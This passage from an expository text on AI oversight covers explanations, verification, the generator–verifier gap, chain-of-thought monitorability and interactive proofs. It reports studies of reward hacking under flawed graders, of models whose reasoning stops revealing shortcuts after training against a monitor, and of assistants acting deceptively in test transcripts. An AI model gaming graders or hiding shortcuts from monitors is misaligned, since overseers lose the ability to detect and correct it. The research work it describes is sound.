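Search results and quotations helped raters when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right, but it also caused raters to over-rely on the model, accepting wrong verdicts on sentences they would have judged better unaided. The overall gain over no assistance was no longer significant. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not fix the over-reliance.

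If the rates in the table held for other sets of sentences, the fullest of these displays would beat the evidence alone once the model was right more than about 74% of the time. But routing sends people the sentences where the model is least reliable, so a display that works well across all the sentences can be a poor choice for those. Jain and colleagues also conclude that designers should test assistance on the cases that routing leaves to people.

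The evidence worked somewhat differently from the explanation in the shipping example. Raters could have found the same web pages themselves, so the quotations mainly saved them work. The raters contributed their own separate reading of the pages. The first row of the table shows that this reading was only weakly tied to the model's errors, since unaided raters did nearly as well where the model was wrong as where it was right.

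In a further round, raters given search results and quotations reached 84.5% accuracy by majority vote on the doubtful sentences. Routing those sentences to them raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, the study's best result and two points above routing to unassisted raters. However, people who had taken part before could join this round, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed.

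A third wave suggests that practice mattered a lot. By then unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing to an unassisted majority gave 90.3%, and routing to a majority with search results and quotations gave 90.5%, so the evidence had lost almost all its benefit. The fullest display, which added the model's confidence to its reasoning and verdicts, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An explanation that adds to a beginner's knowledge may, a few months later, only repeat what she already knows, and its errors can still mislead her.

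### When people and the model fail on the same questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gains on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, long stories, web research and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% and the majority vote of lay raters was right on 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance.

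People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. Confidence was a poor guide to which questions to send to people. On the deception transcripts, it was no better than chance at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers also took 122 questions on which the model had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The model had answered 46 of these correctly and 76 incorrectly. With this help, human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the questions the model got right and from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it got wrong, though the second increase was not significant. Overall, assisted people scored 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

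Xu, Dahmani and colleagues call this over-reliance. People often adopted wrong suggestions, but their accuracy on those questions did not fall, whereas Google DeepMind's raters became less accurate on such questions when they saw reasoning and verdicts. The margins of error for the two gains overlap, so the contrast between them is less certain than it appears from the headline numbers. The second suggestion may have helped some people answer correctly when the first was wrong, although people tended to settle on the first.

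The studies differ more in people's unaided scores. Fact-checkers' unaided accuracy dropped by about 10 points on sentences that the model got wrong. In the broader study it dropped by 24 points, from 43.5% to 19.3%, which suggests that people and the model often failed on the same questions. Part of that contrast may come from the format, since a guess is right half the time on a two-way verdict but almost never on an open question. Still, a display can't help judges use knowledge they don't have.

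The deception transcripts were more promising. In one set, people noticed an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links presented as study materials. In another, people and the model disagreed on about 60% of transcripts. They were answering a yes-or-no question, whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious, so one of them had to be right each time they disagreed. These patterns come from few transcripts, but they suggest that routing could be based on the type of threat when confidence is not a useful guide.

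A different kind of help failed completely on the same material. The model split each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain ones to people. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a gardening lesson. The model produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People might have recognized the trick, but the questions gave them no chance to use what they knew.

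### Knowledge of one's own values

Jain and colleagues argue that people will keep one advantage however capable models become, because people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions about human preferences. Neither their experiment nor the broader one tests this claim, since both used questions with fixed answers.

Whether the judge by definition knows something the model does not depends on what makes an answer right. Suppose the engineer's company asks a model to choose between two refund policies. If the right policy is the one the manager approves today, her approval makes it right. But she approves a policy partly because of what she believes it will do, and the model may know better than she does how many customers will abuse it. The explanation and her preferences are complements, much like the unit in the calculation and the unit in the warehouse. If the right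 policy is the one she will be glad of in a year, her verdict today is itself a prediction, and a model trained on many managers' later regrets could make a better one.

Her knowledge also loses value as models learn to predict it. Suppose the model works out the effects of both policies perfectly and only has to guess which effects she prefers. With the same payoffs as before, letting her check the choice is worth 0.15 if the model guesses right 95% of the time and 0.03 if it guesses right 99% of the time. Her knowledge is worth something as long as the model still makes some errors, but it may be worth less than the time she spends on the check.

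That calculation treats the errors as spread evenly, which they probably wouldn't be. Values change, and a model fitted to past choices is most likely to go wrong in situations unlike any it has seen. Jain and colleagues also make this point, which is stronger than the argument from definition. It supports asking people about new kinds of cases, provided that someone can tell which cases are new. The failure of confidence on the deception transcripts shows that this can be hard. People would also have to keep answering a sample of ordinary questions, because there is no other way to check whether a model still predicts their preferences 99% of the time.

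The manager may have a right to choose the policy even if a model could predict her choice perfectly. That is a reason to leave the decision with her, whether or not she knows anything the model doesn't.

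## How an explanation can make an answer easier to check

An explanation can do part of the judge's computing for her, as the factors of 8,051 did. Without them, the engineer would have to divide 8,051 by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime until one divided it exactly. The first to do so is 83, the 23rd prime, so an explanation that gives 83 and 97 replaces 23 divisions with one multiplication. If the number were a six-hundred-digit product of two large primes, a computer could still multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let ordinary computers find them in a practical time.

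We can value the work that a certificate like this saves by subtracting the value of the engineer's time from her payoff. In the code-change example, with the same payoffs as before, accepting everything yields 0.20, and a perfect check yields 0.80 minus the value of her time. Suppose that checking unaided takes time worth 0.70 and that an explanation cuts this to 0.10. Without the explanation, checking would yield only 0.10, so she does best to accept everything unchecked and get 0.20. With the explanation, she checks and gets 0.70. The explanation is therefore worth 0.50, all of which comes from saved work.

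Making a check easier helps only if the check becomes worth doing. An explanation that reduces the effort of checking from 0.70 to 0.62 has no value, because she is still better off skipping the check.

### What the generator–verifier gap compares

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how well an agent checks answers and how well it produces them. Because it compares two abilities of one agent, the gap doesn't by itself show that a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model, though people often cite it as a reason to think so. Supervision also depends on what the explanation adds and on how the judge's ability to check answers compares with the model's.

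| Comparison | Example | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's solving and checking | Finding the factors of 8,051 takes 23 divisions, and checking them takes one multiplication | Whether the agent can filter answers it could not reliably produce |
| The judge's checking with and without an explanation | The bare answer "not prime" takes 23 divisions to check, and with the factors it takes one multiplication | How much work the explanation saves |
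| The model's checking and the judge's | The model detects a faulty line of code that the engineer would miss | How many detectable errors get past the judge |

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured some of these differences in OpenAI models. They had a model write two answers and compared two ways of choosing the better one. One used the model's own score for whether an answer had flaws. The other used the model's written critiques, which people judged for validity and severity. On summaries, the model's score picked better answers than the critiques did, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. The models apparently detected flaws that they did not put into words. On six-digit addition, the critiques did better. These models are old, but the distinction still matters, because a model that checks answers well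 may not give its judge a check she can carry out.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses almost the same name for a different quantity, which is how often a model's attempts include a right answer minus how often the checker picks one. A large gap in that sense means checking is poor.

### Fok and Weld's thesis

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They support this with 29 experimental results, sorted by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

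| Did the explanation allow verification? | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? | Results | Tasks and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Trivia and Wikipedia questions with written reasons; mazes with a highlighted path; two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive reasons |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 | Sentiment of reviews with highlighted words; logic questions with written reasons; images with similar examples |
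| No | No | 21 | 17 with scores or highlights for important features, in tasks such as predicting reoffending or spotting fake reviews; 2 with image maps; 2 with written reasons |

The perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because whether an explanation allows verification is a judgement, and multiple-choice questions about long texts appear in both groups. The type of explanation also varied with the task. Most of the failures combined feature scores with a task such as predicting reoffending, so we can't tell from the list whether a better explanation would have helped on those tasks.

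Fok and Weld compare the successful cases to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. One such problem is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Every known method of solving it can take exponential time on the hardest networks, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once. Their everyday example is a maze in which the AI claims that a route to the exit exists and highlights one, and the person only has to follow it.

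Mazes are much easier than the hardest problems in NP, since a computer can solve one by exploring each cell at most once. In a 50-by-50 maze, that means exploring up to 2,500 cells, while checking a highlighted path means following perhaps 150. That difference is large enough to matter to a person, so the practical argument doesn't depend on an exponential gap between solving and checking.

They also conjecture that when a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one exit would not help people much, but the shortest paths to all three would. The second claim holds only under certain conditions, because a path proves only that an exit is at most that far away, and a shorter path might exist. The judge would have to trust the model that there are no shorter paths to the other two exits, unless the maze has no loops and so has only one path to each exit.

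Explanations that let people verify answers can make even an inaccurate model useful. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell without error whether each answer is right. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the other images herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake's accuracy rises from 50% to 55% in the same way. The calculation assumes that people are as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as they are overall.

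On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached its answer. A person can check that 83 times 97 is 8,051 however the model found the factors. Conversely, the full list of weights in a large statistical model describes its process exactly but gives a person no practical way to check the answer. Fok and Weld limit the claim to isolated decisions. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with future work has a reason to care how it reasons.

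### How other experiments bear on the thesis

The maze result on the list comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), which treats checking as a choice people make by weighing the effort against the benefits. When the mazes were harder, people used the explanations more and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when people were paid a bonus for doing the task well. So the same explanation may help a judge who has time and a reason to check the answer, but not one who is in a hurry.

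Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. People worked faster with the paragraphs or the explanations than with the full article. Those with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, but those with the explanations missed more errors. This fits the thesis well, because readers can check an answer directly against a paragraph from the source, but they would need to check a model's explanation too. However, the researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a more neutral explanation might have done less harm.

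In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no increase in over-reliance when participants were given written explanations. Participants also had the evidence, and often used it to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

An explanation can replace some of the reasoning a judge would otherwise have to do, as a study of mathematics problems shows. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three small AI models judge whether answers to competition problems were right. When the models could not reason before judging, they were correct 55% of the time with only the answer and 85% with its written justification as well. When they could reason first, they reached 85% from the answer alone. Nineteen undergraduates, who could work on the problems themselves, scored 83.6% without justifications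 and 80.9% with them. With about 150 ratings in each condition, that drop could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign of a benefit.

Zhu and colleagues also compared justifications from seven models. Those from the more accurate models tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because raters missed more of the errors. This may be partly because the errors a strong model still makes are probably on harder problems. Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help raters. It did help to add outside information, such as the results of a fact-check or disagreements with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

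### Answers without a short certificate

The factors prove that 8,051 is not prime. But 8,053 is prime, so the model has no factors to show, and a failed attempt to factor it proves little. Fok and Weld note the same asymmetry in mazes, where an illegal path does not show that no legal one exists.

Sometimes "no" has a different kind of certificate. In a flat maze with no route, the model can trace an unbroken line of wall that separates the entrance from the exit. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number also has a short certificate that it is prime, although the judge has to understand or trust a theorem to use it. For many other problems, nobody knows a short certificate for "no", and most complexity theorists believe that none exists in general. A verifier can still check some of these answers by asking the model randomly chosen questions.

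The engineer could prove the new code faulty by finding one sequence of events in which it charges a customer twice. To accept the code, she needs to know that no such sequence exists among an enormous number of possibilities. A good proof by cases may cover them all, but a short one is not guaranteed to exist.

Refuting a particular wrong answer can be easier or harder than solving the problem. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses systems of up to eight linear equations. Solving such a system takes full elimination, but substituting wrong values into a single equation can be enough to expose the error. The paper also uses logic puzzles that models can feasibly solve, but refuting a wrong answer to these puzzles means combining many clues.

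When an answer is a forecast, a judge can check the records and the reasoning behind the probability, but not the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom later defaults. No explanation written on the day of the decision could have established which applicant that would be. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to grade people on whether they relied on the party more likely to be right, regardless of how the case turned out.

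A certificate can also leave out faults the judge cares about. Suppose half of the model's wrong changes still charge customers twice and the other half open a security hole. A free and perfect check for double charges raises her expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.50, while a check for both faults would raise it to 0.80. Suppose developers then train the model against the double-charge check until all its wrong changes, still 20% of the total, contain security holes. The check would then catch none of them and no longer raise her expected payoff.

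*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a verifier as sound, efficient and resistant to this kind of training. It argues that such verifiers exist only where formal rules settle the answer, as in games, program execution and machine-checked proofs, and that human raters and AI judges fail under enough pressure. The paragraphs in the science-article experiment helped people even though they would not meet this demanding standard, but nobody had trained a model to exploit them.

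### Is checking generally easier than doing?

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in most domains. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong. Still, the reviews provide some information, and reviewing a paper takes about a hundredth of the time needed to write it.

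Leike accepts that there are exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is genuine, and answers designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. If a reviewer can't safely run a piece of code, he thinks rewriting it might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He repeated the signature example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and an audience member pointed out that the opposite is true of digital signatures, which are very hard to forge without the secret key but can be verified by anyone.

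In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the view that checking solutions is generally easy, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. If that view were right, delegating difficult research to AI would be workable. Wentworth thinks that most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he didn't know to look for. Makers have little reason to fix such faults because buyers don't notice them. He expects delegated AI research to have similar unnoticed faults, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to.

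His examples go beyond hard computations. He cannot write down a test for which fridge best serves his long-term values, so he could not check a proof about it either. When a product that needs a hundred workers to do their parts correctly fails, one worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was good. And formally specifying what he wants from outsourced code may take as much work as writing the code.

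Much of the disagreement is over whether the claim is that checking is easy or only that it is easier than doing the work. Wentworth's examples count heavily against the first claim but less heavily against the second. A fridge can have faults that its buyer will never find, and finding them may still be easier than building a better fridge. But a judge who must accept or reject an answer needs the first, stronger claim to be true. If the engineer would take three days to write the change and one day to check it, checking is easier than writing, but she still can't finish it in the twenty minutes she has.

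Producing an answer can even be easier than checking it. A computer can make a six-hundred-digit number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. Someone who receives only the number has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the model also provides the primes, a computer can quickly test that each is prime and that their product matches the number. The judge can therefore require a certificate like this and reject answers without one.

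The drawback of this policy is that the model may be unable to certify some right answers. Suppose that it can certify a share s of its right changes and none of its wrong ones, and that checking takes no time or effort. If s is above a quarter, the engineer should accept only certified changes, and the certificates are worth 0.8s − 0.2 to her, or 0.52 when s is 90%. If s is a quarter or less, the certificates are worth nothing, because the uncertified changes are still right often enough that she accepts them too.

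Requiring a certificate also fails when the judge wrongly believes she has checked it. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Once Heawood pointed it out, others could confirm it far more easily than they could have found it. Leike's case for AI-assisted evaluation, in which a second model looks for flaws, relies on this difference in difficulty. However, a critic's failure to find a flaw does not show that there is none.

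### The gap in language models

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers a checker accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the engineer's first example, clear explanations raised the share of right changes from 80% to 92%, a gain of 12 points. A checker that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time but have a gain of zero, so accuracy alone can make a useless checker look good.

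Models gained little from checking their own answers and most from checking those of unrelated models. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. The strongest models in the study may have had little left to gain because they already checked their work as they went. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from one family, Qwen3, and in 1–2% of outputs from two older families.

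Gains were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. There is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues write that there is none. In the method Rūsiņš Freivalds described in the 1970s, the checker multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, repeating until the chance of missing an error is small. How much easier an answer is to check than to produce can thus depend on whether the checker knows the right method.

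Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognize a fact as true before they could state it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. These results seem to conflict with the small gains that Lu and colleagues found on knowledge questions. One likely reason for the difference is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, while a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible.

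Recognition of this kind is also unreliable when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Recognition doesn't directly help a judge either, because a model that recognizes a true statement has not given her anything to check.

For supervision, the most important case is a weaker checker judging a strong model's answers, and the evidence there is less encouraging. *Variation in Verification* (2025) kept GPT-4o as the checker and varied the model that wrote the answers. Checking helped most when that model was weak to mid-strength, and less when it was strong. The gap in ability between model and judge also did not predict how much judges gained from debate.

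## What a model's written reasoning reveals beyond its answer

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a judge may be able to read it. A model asked whether 8,051 is prime might write that 8,051 equals 90² − 7², which is 83 × 97, and then answer "not prime". The engineer can multiply the two factors from the reasoning, just as she could when the model gave them as an explanation.

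A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and produces the answer partly from that text, whereas an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Even so, whether the chain of thought reveals anything beyond the answer depends on what the judge wants to know and what else she can see.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, describe the situation with a graph. Write Q for the prompt, Z for the written reasoning, A for the output, and Y for the attribute the reader wants to detect. Y might be correctness, or whether a program passes its tests without solving the problem. The graph is

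Q → Z, (Q, Z) → A, (Q, A) → Y.

The model writes its reasoning from the prompt, then its output from both. The attribute depends only on the prompt and the output, perhaps with some independent randomness. A monitor is a program that reads the reasoning to detect the attribute. In this analysis, monitors also see the prompt but not the output.

### How much the reasoning can add to the prompt

Let δ be the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

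0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | Q)),

with the mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The best guess is the most probable value of the attribute. Reading the reasoning can't raise the probability of the best guess by more than the total shift in the probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, that shift is at most the square root of twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the old and new probabilities are. The average of this divergence over all prompts and reasoning is the mutual information.

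Suppose the engineer has seen the request but not the code, and 80% of such changes turn out right. The reasoning looks clear for 90% of right changes and 30% of wrong ones. If she guesses "right" when it looks clear and "wrong" otherwise, she is correct 86% of the time, 6 points more than if she always guessed "right". The signal carries 0.21 bits, or about 0.145 nats, so the bound allows a gain of up to 54 points, although she could gain at most 20 because she started at 80%. If the reasoning instead looks clear for 55% of right changes and 45% of wrong ones, the gain is zero and the bound is 8 points.

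The bound is therefore loose. It is most useful when the reasoning contains no information about the attribute, because it then shows that the reasoning cannot improve accuracy at all. A second result gives the minimum information needed for a given accuracy. If the attribute is as uncertain as a coin toss, a monitor needs at least 0.12 bits from the reasoning to be right 70% of the time, and at least 0.71 bits to be right 95% of the time.

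Reasoning can also say a great deal about the output and nothing about the attribute. The chain rule gives

I(A; Z | Q) = I(Y; Z | Q) + I(A; Z | Q, Y).

The left side is the information that the reasoning and the output share. The first term on the right is the part about the attribute, and the second is the rest. Suppose the new code will use one of two libraries with equal probability, and the choice doesn't affect whether the code works. Reasoning that only names the library carries one bit of information about the output and none about correctness. If the left side is zero, both terms on the right must also be zero. A monitor therefore needs shared information to gain anything, but shared information alone is not enough.

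Emmons and others found in 2025 that monitoring works better on tasks a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. On such tasks, the reasoning must share information with the output, but that information may not concern the fault the judge is worried about.

### A perfect reader who also sees the output

In the graph, the reasoning can affect the attribute only through the output. Once a perfect reader has the prompt and the output, the reasoning has nothing left to add:

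I(Y; Z | Q, A) = 0.

The data-processing result also applies to text written before the answer, so a perfect reader of the reasoning alone could do no better than a perfect reader of the output.

The result holds only if the reader sees the whole prompt. In the shipping example, the warehouse sent its file of weights straight to the model, so the engineer didn't see it, and reasoning that mentioned kilograms would give her evidence of which unit the model had used. A perfect reader who had the file could calculate the charge in both units and see which total the model had returned.

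### Why imperfect readers may do better with the reasoning

An ideal monitor uses the reasoning to predict what the model will write, then judges whether that output has the attribute. A real monitor can fail at either step. Anwar and colleagues call the first failure the information gap and the second elicitation error. They prove that a real monitor loses at most √(2ε) in accuracy, where ε is no larger than the sum of the two errors.

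Suppose the reasoning describes code that will save a payment's reference number before contacting the payment provider. The engineer might misinterpret the reasoning and expect the code to save the number afterwards. Or she might predict the code exactly but not notice that a second request could arrive between the two steps. In that case she has failed to recognise the fault, and she would probably have missed it in the finished code too.

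Practice on a particular model's reasoning and outputs can help a judge interpret them, but recognising a fault takes more skill, more time or a clearer account of what to look for. Anwar and colleagues expect recognition to be the larger problem with current models. They also note that a model reading its own reasoning has no information gap, by construction. The model may still fail to recognise a fault, and the judge would need a reason to believe its report.

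An appendix to the paper shows that a practical reader of the reasoning can still outperform a practical reader of the output. It uses the measure of usable information from Xu, Zhao and others, which counts only what a limited set of prediction rules can extract. The reader of the reasoning is sure to do better if the reasoning contains more usable information than the output and the difference is larger than the two readers' combined shortfalls from the best rules available to them.

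For example, suppose the best available rule extracts 0.40 bits about correctness from the reasoning and 0.15 bits from the code. If the reader of the reasoning extracts 0.05 bits less than that rule and the reader of the code extracts 0.10 bits less, the theorem guarantees the first reader a lead of at least 0.10 bits. The actual lead is 0.30 bits because the second reader's shortfall widens it, so the stated condition is stricter than necessary.

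Such a lead can come from information like the factors of 8,051. If the reasoning had contained only the claim that the number "has no obvious structure of a prime", she would have had more to read but no more usable information.

### Training a model to write informative reasoning

Training can change how informative a model's reasoning is, because the model writes that reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks whose flawed grading let a model earn full reward by taking a shortcut. The first task was short Python problems with two visible tests and one hidden test. The second was hard mathematics problems whose grader also accepted some wrong answers. The third was translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the grader checked only that the result compiled.

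The experiment compared three rewards. The first came from the flawed grader alone. The second added a reward when a monitor, another 7-billion-parameter model, found no sign of a shortcut in the reasoning. The third added a further reward for informative reasoning. This last reward measured how much more probable an output was given its own reasoning than it was, on average, given the reasoning from the model's 16 attempts at the same prompt. Nobody had to label outputs as honest or dishonest.

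The table gives averages from the end of training. Its last column shows the accuracy a monitor would have had by approving everything, which is 100% minus the rate of shortcuts.

| Task | Reward | Shortcuts | Genuine successes | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | grader | 96% | 3% | 92% | 4% |
| Python | grader and monitor | 72% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
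| Python | grader, monitor and informative reasoning | 12% | 71% | 89% | 88% |
| Mathematics | grader | 99% | 1% | 32% | 1% |
| Mathematics | grader and monitor | 97% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Mathematics | grader, monitor and informative reasoning | 1% | 19% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean | grader | 85% | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| Lean | grader and monitor | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Lean | grader, monitor and informative reasoning | 26% | 23% | 51% | 74% |

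Rewarding the model for the monitor's approval made the monitor nearly useless on all three tasks. On mathematics and Lean, the monitor already missed most shortcuts when only the grader supplied the reward, so reasoning can become uninformative even if nobody trains against a monitor.

The third reward greatly reduced shortcuts and increased genuine successes. The monitor's high accuracy in those runs is limited evidence that it can detect shortcuts, because few were left to catch. On Python, the monitor was barely more accurate than one that approved everything, and on the other two tasks it was less accurate because it raised many false alarms. The results are stronger evidence that the reward discourages shortcuts than that it helps a monitor find them.

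Scores from a separate model are better evidence that the reasoning itself improved. The model rated how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the third reward raised this score from 1.7 to 2.6 on Python and from 1.0 to 2.5 on Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on mathematics. Scores for how easily a person could follow the reasoning were between 3.9 and 4 in every run, including those where the monitor missed almost every shortcut, so reasoning can be easy to follow and still contain very little of what a reader needs to know.

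A model could also raise the measure by copying its output into the reasoning. With the third reward, 53% of the Lean reasoning contained the complete final output, compared with none when the researchers rewarded only faithful translations. Removing the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any task. The Lean model often seemed to be drafting its answer in the reasoning.

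The extra reward also has drawbacks. Models trained with correct grading succeeded on 78% of the Python problems, 24% of the mathematics problems and 34% of the Lean translations, all above the best figures in the table. The reward uses the model's own probabilities to measure how informative the reasoning is, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone else can understand that reasoning. The reward was also less reliable in another experiment, where the goals of the task and the monitor directly conflicted.

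### Faithfulness and motives

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A judge can sometimes detect a behaviour from unfaithful reasoning, as *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) points out, so faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor are separate properties.

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a misleading hint to a prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that the results vary widely between models and types of hint. It also describes work that used probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) and found that models often settle on an answer early but keep writing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that models can leave out the true causes of their decisions, though it cites other work in which explanations had predictive power.

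This may not matter for one isolated answer, as Fok and Weld argued, but motives are different. Suppose two models return the same correct code in response to the same prompt. One would have fixed the fault in any case, while the other fixed it only because it expected a careful review. Even a perfect reader couldn't tell the models apart from the prompt and the output. The motive depends on something outside both, so the graph no longer applies. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not cover properties of the model itself, such as whether it is aware of its situation.

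Here written reasoning could give even a perfect reader new information, but only if one of the two models is more likely than the other to write it. Otherwise, her odds on which model she has stay the same. The difference between the models may not matter to her when she is deciding on one change that she can check, but it matters much more when she is deciding whether to let the model make the next thousand changes without review.

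It may be unrealistic to expect complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment can't have a short explanation that specifies all of its behaviour. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from a given input. The explanation's length plus the system's average prediction error must be at least roughly the average complexity.

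That shortest program is never much longer than the output, so the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than a typical output. The inequality also concerns everything a system might do, so it doesn't rule out a short, faithful account of why a model made one particular change to a payment program.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing about the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model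 writes in its reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report on the model. The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, so the drop in open discussion of shortcuts did not reflect better behaviour. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although two runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

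Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions use a shortcut and that honest solutions never mention one. At the first rate, a judge who finds no mention in the reasoning should put the chance of a shortcut at 1.2%. At the second rate, she should put it at 3.9%, or 5.0% if shortcuts have also become 26% more common. If she doesn't know that training has changed the reasoning, she will still assume 1.2%.

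## Interactive proofs: what a limited verifier can certify by asking questions

A judge who reads a model's reasoning sees only what the model wrote. If training has made that text less revealing, reading it more closely may not help, but she can also question the model. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much a limited questioner can learn from a powerful party she does not trust. If the model can't predict her questions, she can confirm some claims that have no known short written proof.

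*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) sets out the basic model. A prover with unlimited computing power, which may lie, exchanges messages with a verifier, which then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The verifier's computing time is limited to a polynomial in the length of the question, but it can toss coins in private. In our terms, the verifier is the judge and the prover is the AI model.

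The exchange is an interactive proof if it has two properties. Completeness means the verifier almost always accepts a true claim when the prover follows the rules. Soundness means she almost never accepts a false one, whatever the prover does. Repeating the exchange makes both kinds of error rarer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works, because soundness depends only on her own random coin tosses.

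### Why unpredictable questions help

Suppose the engineer has two diagrams of the cables between 200 servers. The model claims that they show different networks, meaning that no renaming of the servers would turn one diagram into the other. If the networks were the same, the model could prove it by listing which server in one diagram matches which in the other, but no such list can prove that they differ.

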